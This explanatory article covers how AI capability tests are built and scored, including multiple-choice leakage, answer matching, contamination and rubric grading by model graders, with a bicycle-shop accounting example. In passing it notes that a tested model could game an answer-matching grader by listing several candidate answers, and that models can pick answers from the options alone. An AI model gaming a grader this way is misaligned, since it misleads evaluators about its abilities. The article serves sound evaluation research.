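# Task formats for measuring AI capabilities, and what pilot tests of them are for

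## What a capability test consists of

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Most current evaluations test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or agents, which are language models that can use tools to browse, edit files and run programs. Developers use evaluations to compare models. Governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and businesses use them to decide whether a model can do work they now pay people for. A test can be a few hundred multiple-choice questions that a computer marks in minutes, or a single week-long project that experts then review in detail. These two formats differ greatly in cost and in the conclusions they can support.

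### Four parts, shown on GSM8K

Every evaluation starts from a *construct*, the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. An ability can't be observed directly, so the evaluator chooses a *task* that should draw on it. Each question or assignment in the task is an *item*. A *scoring rule* turns the AI's output into a number, and someone then makes a *claim* based on that number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many systems to compare them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences using this scheme, but calls the construct a "phenomenon" and the scoring rule a "metric".

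Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic that OpenAI released in 2021. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is answering word problems. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers compose about 8,500 problems and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary calculation. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out that four batches make eight dozen, that eight dozen is 96 cookies, and that each person gets 6.

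The scoring rule is exact match against an answer key, the list of correct answers. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typical way to apply it. The model writes out a solution in ordinary text, a short program picks out the last number, and the solution counts as correct only if that number equals the one in the key. The construct is reasoning, but the score depends only on this final number. A model that reasoned correctly but ended with "so 6 cookies for each of the 16" would fail the item, because its last number is 16. Conversely, Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and those pass.

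A capability test also includes a claim. In educational testing, claims are statements about the knowledge, skills or abilities of test takers who reach a given level, according to the Maryland State Department of Education's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*. A 97% score on GSM8K measures performance on 1,000 word problems. Someone could use that score to make the modest claim that the model can do multi-step grade-school arithmetic, or the much larger claim that it can reason mathematically. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun of a test derived from GSM8K, sets about the right limit on such claims: near-perfect scores show that models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, but evidence about advanced mathematics has to come from harder tests.

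That derived test also shows how the items can undermine a claim. In 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Apple had not released those items, so the 2026 rerun used newly generated remarks, which caused a similar drop before they were filtered. But many of them were not clearly irrelevant. A careful reader might well use last month's price for the same goods, for instance. An audit kept only 117 of 945 items, and on those the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is small, and a second, more lenient auditor disagreed about many borderline items, but the result also held on the items it selected. On this evidence, much of the apparent failure of reasoning was a reasonable response to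 unclear questions.

### The choices that define a task format

A *task format* is the kind of item an evaluation uses. It covers what the AI receives, what it must produce and how the evaluator scores the result. Responses can be closed, where the AI picks from listed options, or open, where it composes the answer itself. GSM8K falls between the two, since the model writes freely but only one number is right. Among the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, all published by 2024, 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items, 38.5% used free answers of a few words, and 46.4% used longer free answers.

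Items also differ in length. An item may call for a single answer, or it may be an *agent task*, in which the AI takes many steps with tools and each step affects the next. Unlike a wrong answer to one exam question, a mistake in an agent task can carry forward, as when a wrong entry early in a spreadsheet throws off every total below it.

A capability test also needs a way to score answers. An answer key is enough when only one answer is right. When many answers are right but a machine can check them, a program can score them, for example by running the code that a model has written. Essays, plans and reports need a *rubric*, a set of written criteria with points or levels, and either a person or a *model grader*, a second language model, to apply it. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact match at least in part, 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings. The mix has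 probably shifted since then. The scorer can also change while the tasks stay the same. OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark of long work assignments for human experts to grade, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that people commonly report results from a version that a language model grades. It is safer to treat results from the two versions as different measurements.

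Finally, a score can be absolute or comparative. An absolute score is a percentage of items or rubric points, which is easy to compute but hard to translate into "good enough". A comparative score compares the AI's work with a person's, often through *pairwise comparison*, in which a judge decides which of two pieces is better or calls a tie. The person's work provides a standard for "good enough", but that standard depends heavily on who the people were and how hard they tried.

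### A running example: a small company's monthly accounts

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop wants to know whether an AI can prepare the shop's monthly accounts. That means recording the month's sales and bills, matching them against the bank statement, assigning costs to the right month, and producing a profit statement and a balance sheet. Each task format would test a different part of this job.

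| Format | What happens | How the evaluator gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer key | The AI answers: "The shop pays £6,000 on 1 January for a year's insurance. How much is January's expense?" | A program compares the answer with the key, £500. |
| Written answer with a rubric | The AI explains how to record a customer's deposit on a bicycle that the shop has not yet delivered. | An accountant or a model grader gives points, for instance for treating the deposit as money the shop owes. |
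| Expert-judged work | The AI turns a tidy ledger into finished accounts. | Accountants compare them with a bookkeeper's version, without knowing which is which. |
| Agent task | The AI gets the accounting software, the bank statement and a folder of invoices, one of them a duplicate, and has to close the month. | A program checks the final balances, or a person reads the record of what the AI did. |
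| Uplift study | Bookkeepers close the month, half of them with the AI and half without. | The evaluator compares the two groups' errors and hours. |

At least three benchmarks test AI models on accounting. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, agents work through 160 tasks in 10 simulated companies, and the score is the share of expert-written criteria that the work meets. Claude Fable 5 led at the 2026 release with 56.4% on a typical attempt. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) uses 101 tasks on one company's books, from single journal entries to the month-end close, and lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 78.2%. Those figures match 81 and 79 tasks, a difference of two. The 56% and 80% scores don't show progress in accounting, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the first scores criteria met while the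 second scores tasks. A third test, AccountingBench from the research group Penrose Labs, had 2025 models close the books of a real business, as Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports.

### Elicitation, baselines and the quality of a score

The same model can do well or badly on the same items depending on how the evaluator sets it up. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that an evaluator uses to get the best performance out of a model. In an early example from 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to write out its working before answering, and it solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems; when they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now commits its signatories to methods that minimise under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's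 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists measures from the Code, including more computing time per answer, better tools and further training. Evaluators can also overstate a model's performance by adjusting their prompts on the same items they later report.

A *human baseline* is the set of scores that a defined group of people get on the same items. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is poor or strong (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The GSM8K paper says that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but this is an estimate of difficulty, and a baseline would need scores from actual students. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison to human scores.

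*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be across different items, graders or runs of the same kind. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American Educational Research Association's testing standards, counts differences between qualified raters as error. If one accountant gives the bicycle shop's accounts 55 points and another gives the same accounts 80, the score depends partly on which accountant did the grading.

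*Validity* is how far the evidence supports the claim someone bases on a score. An AI might score 98% on a bookkeeping vocabulary quiz every time. The score would be very reliable, but it would hardly support the claim that the AI can close a month's books.

A *pilot test* is a small trial run that checks the evaluation rather than the AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with small runs on part of the data to catch faults before the full run. An evaluator who first tried three of the bicycle shop's items might discover that the "duplicate" invoice looks exactly like a genuine repeat order, so an AI that pays it has done nothing wrong.

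### Interpretable, natural, deployable

The most realistic format isn't always the best choice, because an evaluation has to balance realism against other properties. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, lists three, drawn from work in 2024 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on designing tests of AI as a scientific assistant. An evaluation should be interpretable, meaning that it gives a precise result which developers and policymakers can understand; natural, meaning that it resembles real use; and deployable, meaning that it is practical to run on each new model as it comes out.

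Some researchers regard the *uplift study* as the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is. One group of people gets the model, a control group gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task, sometimes for weeks. This measures what people want to know, but it is slow and expensive. Short questions with an answer key are quick and cheap to run once experts have written them, but they may test something no user would ever need. An average score across all of biology can also hide one narrow field in which a model is already very capable.

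AISI's compromise was the long-form task, in which a model writes step-by-step instructions for a scientific procedure and a model grader applies an expert's rubric. A human expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer, compared with a few minutes for an ordinary test question. Experts have to write a new rubric for every task, so the set of tasks grows slowly. The model also never has to deal with a failed experiment, and Pencharz and colleagues say it is unclear how well a model's written plan predicts how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

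These properties are hard to combine because fixed inputs and mechanical marking, which make a test easy to run, are mostly missing from real work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points out that tasks relevant to the real world seldom have short right-or-wrong answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing automated scoring also draws evaluators towards testing abilities that machines can score easily. In the accounting case, that would mean many questions about insurance and few about whether an odd invoice warrants a phone call to the supplier.

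"Interpretable" is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on the claim. The £500 insurance question is entirely interpretable as evidence that an AI can spread a prepaid cost over a year. An average score on 500 such questions is harder to interpret as evidence that the AI can replace a bookkeeper. The trade-off is therefore mild for narrow claims and severe for broad ones, which are usually what owners and governments want.

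Using several formats together eases the problem somewhat. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. In NIST's later draft framework, which ANSI summarises in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), an assessment consists of several test events, each tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

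### Direct and indirect measures

All the formats so far require someone to run the AI, but researchers can also ask experts what AI can do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried both approaches in a project that compares AI with human skills. In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva calls a measure direct if it comes from standardised tests of AI systems, such as benchmarks and competitions like robot football. Indirect measures rely on second-hand evaluation, such as expert surveys and reviews of published results.

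Experts can contribute to both direct tests and indirect measures, and the difference is whether an AI system did the work. An accountant who grades accounts produced by an AI is scoring a direct test, while one who reads a description of the month-end close and estimates whether current AI could manage it is supplying an indirect measure.

Indirect measures, such as expert ratings, can cover tasks for which no good test exists. In 2022 the OECD project asked 12 experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from occupational exams. The exams it drew on include work such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient. But the experts' estimates rest on direct results, so they can be no more current than the results the experts know about. The experts also have to imagine the system they are rating. When the project collected ratings on adult numeracy questions in 2021, the experts disagreed strongly, partly because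 some imagined a single system that could handle every question and others imagined a collection of narrow systems. A direct test avoids this ambiguity because the evaluator has to choose a system before running the test.

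## Questions with an answer key

The cheapest direct tests of an AI system use *multiple-choice* questions or *short-answer* questions, which are answered with a number, a name or a few words. MMLU, for years the standard multiple-choice benchmark, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

### From prompt to score

For the bicycle shop's insurance question, the evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, four lettered options (say £6,000, £3,000, £500 and £0) and an instruction on how to reply. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They instructed the model either to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, or to write only a single letter.

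A program then has to find the answer in the reply. Raman and colleagues' program searches for the box and, if there isn't one, takes whatever follows the word "Answer:". It compares the answer with the key and records a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these, so 850 matches on 1,000 items give a score of 85%.

Finding the answer in a model's reply can go wrong, as with the GSM8K reply whose last number was 16. Moroni, Gioffré and colleagues (2025) note that several factors can change the reported score at this step, especially when the model writes freely before it chooses an answer, although evaluators think of the step as simple. Short answers also need a rule for what counts as matching the key. Raman and colleagues round the key to as many significant figures as the model gives. If the key is 2.887, then 2.9 and 2.89 are both right and 2.88 is wrong.

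### The correction for guessing

A model that picks at random gets about a quarter of four-option items right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. On average it will score *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.25. Solving for *p* gives the usual correction:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, a score of 85% on four-option items becomes (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 80%. With ten options, chance is only 10%, and the same 85% becomes 83%. Random guessing scores zero on average after the correction, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare. The correction doesn't change the order of models on a single benchmark if every item has the same number of options.

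Some exams get the same result by subtracting points. With four options and a third of a point off for each wrong answer, 85 right and 15 wrong make 80. Test takers lose nothing by leaving an item blank, so this method also rewards them for recognizing what they don't know. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend it for AI in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025). They note that it is rare in human testing, where it may cause anxiety, but they don't consider anxiety a concern when testing language models.

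The formula assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is often false. Suppose a model has the answer to 60 of 100 questions and can rule out two of the four options on the other 40. If it guesses between the remaining two, it will get about 80 right in total, and the correction will turn that into 73%, still 13 points too high.

### Why evaluators like the format

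*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls multiple choice the workhorse of language-model evaluation and describes it as cheap, exact and needing no judge. The marking is also repeatable, because the same extracted letter always gets the same mark. Evaluators can also use many items. A thousand short questions could cover prepaid costs, deposits, depreciation, sales tax and much else, while a single month-end close covers only what happened in the shop that month.

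Multiple choice is much less common in real use than in tests of models. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber found that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. In a collection of real ChatGPT queries, they estimate that users asked the model to evaluate or compare things they had given it only 7.2% of the time. In nearly all the other queries, users asked it to produce something.

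### Picking an answer and producing one

That difference matters because picking is easier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain that a model that can reliably check a proposed answer can solve any multiple-choice item by checking each option in turn. A model that can solve multiple-choice items can't necessarily check a proposed answer, because one of the options is guaranteed to be right. The model needs only some feature that separates the right option from the wrong ones, and that feature may have little to do with the subject.

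Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. It asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The answer is zero, since the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. When Google's Gemma 3 27B answered without seeing the options, it counted only the gas's entropy change and wrote 2.89 joules per kelvin. That figure isn't among the options, which would hint at the mistake to a model that could see them. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solve the problem first and, if no option fits, try again or go through the options one by one. In this case the options also reveal the answer, because zero is the only one without a unit.

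Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI relies more on open questions than on multiple choice, partly because models can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong options.

### Answering without the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal by hiding the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger did this with four open models and three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases the models beat always choosing the most common letter. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations.

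Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on items it hadn't seen. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) prompted GPT-5 and other models to do this without special training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) also prompted models without special training, using an examination for Ukrainian judges.

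| Benchmark | Model | Chance | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 93% | 91% | Chandak and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 50% | 83% | 66% | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the image hidden too) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 51% | 46% | Chandak and colleagues |
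| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 41% | 34% | Chandak and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 34% | 27% | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 39% | 19% | Chandak and colleagues |
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5, prompted | 25% | 55.7% | 41% | Balepur, Desai and Rudinger |
| UA-JudgeExam (Ukrainian law, filtered) | GPT-5.6, prompted | 25% | 51.5% | 35% | Ovcharov |

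The results from trained models show how much information the options contain, but a model without that training may use less of it. Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training.

Part of the leak comes from how people and programs write wrong options. GPT-4 Turbo generated MMLU-Pro's extra options, and the corrected options-only score is higher on MMLU-Pro than on the original MMLU. Sometimes one option stands out. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling.

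Removing the leak is difficult. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, and the trained model did better on it than on the original (93% against 87%). Ovcharov tried a systematic filter on the judges' examination, which has 11,990 four-option items. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, each item's options eight times in random orders, without the question, and dropped every item it got right five or more times. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

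Ovcharov also checked whether such scores could come from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29%. Correcting for this preference removed almost all of its advantage over chance, while GPT-5.6 kept an advantage of 26.5 points. The strong models were using the content of the options to identify the one that sounded like real law.

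It's debatable whether answering from the options alone is cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the models' written reasoning and found some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model then picked the right answer, and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but this reasoning passed several standard checks. A high options-only score makes a test poor evidence for claims about applying knowledge to a particular question, since the model can often do without the question, but it doesn't prove that the test is worthless.

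It also doesn't show how much a normal score depends on elimination. Eltahir and colleagues estimate this with *answer pooling*. For example, they put all 20 options from five questions about one passage into a single list, and the model has to assign one option to each question. A wrong option for one question may now be the right answer to another. A model that recognises the right answers should keep its score, while one that had been eliminating weak options should lose some of it. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Scores didn't fall when the extra options came from unrelated passages, so the longer list wasn't the cause.

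This is consistent with Ovcharov's result. The strongest models can infer the most from the options alone, but they usually know the answer anyway when they see the question, so weaker models gain more from elimination in an ordinary test. But Eltahir and colleagues ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so the gains could be different for models that reason at length.

### Answer matching

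The obvious remedy is to remove the options, but a correct answer can then be worded in several ways. If "£500", "five hundred pounds" and "one-twelfth of the premium" are all correct, a program looking for an exact match will reject two of them. *Answer matching* uses a second language model to grade the answers instead. The tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. The second model is given the question, the reference answer from the key and the tested model's answer, so it can judge whether the two answers mean the same thing without having to solve the problem itself.

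Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which has the same form as the correction for guessing. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so perfect agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0. On competition mathematics, where exact rules can settle which answers are right, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek v3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge answers without the reference. Agreement between multiple-choice results and the correctness of free answers was only 0.26.

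Two of the researchers hand-graded free-text replies to 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* reports a similar result from a smaller check in November 2026: on a random sample, an automated grader with reference answers agreed with two people 92.9% and 90.6% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 92.7% of the time.

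Matching also cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models and both benchmarks when Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, and it cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Most of the expense is in generating the tested model's replies, which are longer when the model has options to consider.

A matcher's verdicts are nearly, but not perfectly, repeatable. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that a second grading gave the same verdict 99.7% of the time with a reference answer and 97.3% without one. In *SanSi* (2026), 97.4% of answers kept the same label when the researchers reworded the grader's instructions.

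Matchers can also accept answers they shouldn't. In five replies in the LongMemEval check, the tested model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The grader marked all five correct. A model could exploit this by listing several possible answers, and Chandak and colleagues did not test their matchers against this. The *SanSi* grader labels a reply that lists several candidates "hedged" and doesn't count it as correct.

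The bigger restriction is that each question needs a single right answer that a reader can identify without seeing options, which rules out "Which of the following is true?" When Chandak and colleagues filtered for suitable questions, they removed more than half of their items, including many in law, history and psychology, and the remaining set leaned more towards science and mathematics. Converting an old multiple-choice benchmark therefore changes what it covers, so writing new questions may be better.

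### Contamination and saturation

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them. The model's score then partly reflects memory and overstates how well it would do on new questions, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways this happens: developers collect the benchmark's own files from the web, collect blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the items, train on exercises that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately include the items to raise a score. Keyed questions are especially exposed because a short item and its answer are easy to copy and memorize.

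Contamination was a real possibility with the judges' examination. Ovcharov released the benchmark in August 2026, but the Ukrainian authorities had published the questions and answers in July 2024, before developers trained most of the strong models he tested. To check for exposure, he hid one wrong option from each item in a sample and asked models to reproduce it word for word. An examiner invents the wrong options, so a model can't derive them from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the hidden option on 8.6% of suitable items, which suggests some exposure. It was no better at answering those items from the options alone than it was at answering others, so memory probably doesn't explain its options-only score. The check is weaker evidence about scores with the question visible, where the best result is 95.8%, by GPT-5.6 on a sample of the filtered items.

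Contamination is easier to suspect than to correct for. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that exposure doesn't help every model equally and may not change their ranking. Evaluators can keep the questions private or keep replacing them, but new questions can still be contaminated if they draw on old material.

A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates the best models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once many models have scored above roughly 90%, and gives MMLU as an example. Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare. GPT-5.6 got the top score on the 2026 judges' examination, 95.8%, which leaves little room to measure anything better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.0% on the same sample, so the test still separates weaker models well. Near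 the top, mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. Ovcharov extracted the examination a second time with independent software, which confirmed the key for 98.4% of items. Any errors in the remaining 1.6% could hide a small difference between two excellent models.

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which is slow. Answer pooling, which combines the options from several questions into one list, can make a test somewhat harder without new questions. On QuALITY, the best model answered every question in a group correctly 79% of the time with ordinary multiple choice and 68% of the time with pooled options. Evaluators can raise the difficulty further by pooling more questions, but the right answer is always on the list, so the model still only has to recognise it.

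### What a well-built keyed test measures well

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber criticize multiple choice, but they think it works for reading comprehension and for checking objective facts. It also suits tasks that consist of choosing. The bicycle shop has a fixed list of accounts, such as rent, repairs and insurance, and someone has to assign each invoice to one of them. A multiple-choice item closely resembles that part of the bookkeeping.

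Leaks aren't inevitable either. Ovcharov found none in the four-option part of LEXam, a benchmark drawn from law exams. Its options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing on their own. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reported that a model could get only 35% to 38% on school science questions from the options alone, and took this as a sign that the questions were sound. GPT-5 has since reached 55.7% from the options alone on ARC, which also tests school science, so the earlier result is now weaker evidence. The options-only check is worth repeating whenever a much stronger model appears.

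Ordinary rules for writing exams help too. In one ARC item about heat-releasing reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked.

Keyed tests also seem to rank models reasonably well. Model rankings from ordinary and pooled multiple choice correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 on four text benchmarks, but only at 0.65 to 0.82 on images and video. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for performance without options as long as models finished reasoning before they saw the options. An evaluator can arrange this by asking for a worked answer first, then showing the options and requiring a single letter, but this is hard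 to enforce with models that always reason before replying.

A keyed test can also measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. Eltahir and colleagues deleted some correct answers from the answer pools and allowed the model to answer "none". Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that still had a correct answer, at about 75%. On the questions without one, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose an answer anyway 28% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 70% of the time. Most multiple-choice tests never include this case, although it comes up in work such as bookkeeping, when an invoice fits none of a shop's accounts.

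## Written answers graded against a rubric

Suppose the bicycle shop takes a £200 deposit for a bicycle it will deliver next month, and an evaluator asks an AI how to record it. A good explanation can take many forms, so the evaluator grades the AI's response against a rubric instead of an answer key.

### Writing the rubric

AISI asks open questions that call for replies of 100 to 400 words. Its experts write guidance for each question describing a correct, a partially correct and an incorrect answer. For the deposit question, the guidance might be:

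- Correct: records the deposit as money the shop owes the customer, and moves it to sales when the shop delivers the bicycle.
- Partially correct: records the deposit as money owed, but leaves out when it becomes a sale.
- Incorrect: counts the deposit as a sale straight away.

The question has to match the guidance. If the evaluator asks only how to record the deposit today, an accountant could answer perfectly and still lose marks for not mentioning delivery. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore revise questions and guidance together, usually over two or three rounds in which people or AI systems try the questions. When answers are hard to grade, they take that as a sign that the guidance needs work. They include a grade for partially correct answers because it can show that models are getting close to an ability.

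*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examines how changes to a rubric affect how well model graders agree with people. According to Han and Kim's summary in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), agreement tends to improve when the rubric includes representative examples and context and when each criterion is graded separately, but it is lower with more complex rubrics.

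### The petunia task

AISI's long-form tasks need much longer rubrics. In one task, the model writes instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. The pesticide kills petunias by disabling an enzyme, so the plan has to add a gene for a resistant version. The gene has to go into the chloroplasts, small compartments with their own DNA inside plant cells. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen doesn't carry the new gene. A plan that identifies the enzyme and the right place for the gene scores at least 1 out of 10. Higher scores require laboratory details and advice on what to do when a step fails.

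The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The model grader works upwards, stops at the first requirement the plan doesn't meet, and returns the highest level the plan fully met. Pencharz and colleagues designed the score to reflect how likely the plan is to succeed if someone follows it as written. They call a plan that scores 5 or more "feasible". A plan that scores below 5 is missing something fundamental and would fail.

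Very different plans can get the same score because the grader stops at the first gap. Suppose plans A and B both omit a critical component that the rubric requires at level 3, so both score 2/10. Adding that component would raise plan A only to 3/10, because it also falls short at level 4, but would raise plan B to 8/10.

AISI separates such plans with *partial credits*. It combines the requirements from every level into a single list and gives each one 1 to 4 points, depending on its importance and difficulty. The grader awards points for each requirement the plan includes. If the whole list were worth 60 points, plan A might earn 15 (25%) and plan B 45 (75%). Plan B is clearly better and probably needs only one correction to work, but anyone who followed it as written would still fail. The 0–10 score is therefore the one to use for claims about whether a model can supply a working plan.

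When AISI ran the task on models from late 2024, the grader judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both scores depend on the experts having thought of every good approach. If a plan uses a valid method that isn't in the rubric, the grader will wrongly give it a low score. Pencharz and colleagues add that only a few experts set the feasibility threshold, and say they would prefer a rubric based on a larger group's consensus.

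### The model grader

Having experts grade every answer would cost too much and take too long, so AISI uses a model for most of the grading. For short written answers, the grader's prompt contains the question, the guidance, the answer and two examples of correct grading. The grader has to reason step by step and then give one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. It has to treat the guidance as exhaustive, so it can't give credit for other true statements, but it should accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning. The "no answer" grade lets AISI calculate accuracy both on all questions and on only those the tested model attempted.

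A grader can give the same answer different grades on different occasions. AISI runs the grader ten times on each long-form plan and reports the median, so a couple of stray grades make little difference. For short answers, it can use the most common grade, and five runs are often enough. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen got larger improvements from better prompts than from repetition. Some recent graders are quite stable. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that eight gradings by GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria.

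Repeated grading doesn't help if the grader misreads the rubric the same way every time, so AISI compares the grader's scores with those of human experts. When a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each question set. AISI checks how closely the grader agrees with them and whether it is too generous or too harsh towards answers from particular models or from people. On finished question sets, agreement is typically 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that did well on a weak model's answers may do badly on a stronger model's, because these are often more detailed and can expose gaps in the rubric.

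For long-form tasks, AISI randomly selects five plans per task from those the grader passed and asks two experts to grade them. Later, for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, two models graded the plans against a 10-point rubric with the same threshold, and AISI then had some of the plans tried out in a laboratory. A laboratory trial can reveal that the rubric itself is wrong, which experts can't discover just by applying it.

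### Graders that agree and graders that are right

On the petunia task, experts downgraded more than 70% of a small sample of plans that the grader had passed. Many of these plans used a generic "transformation vector", the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast. The rubric required a specific, named vector, but the grader tended to accept generic ones. The experts followed the rubric closely rather than applying their own standards, so the grader had misapplied it.

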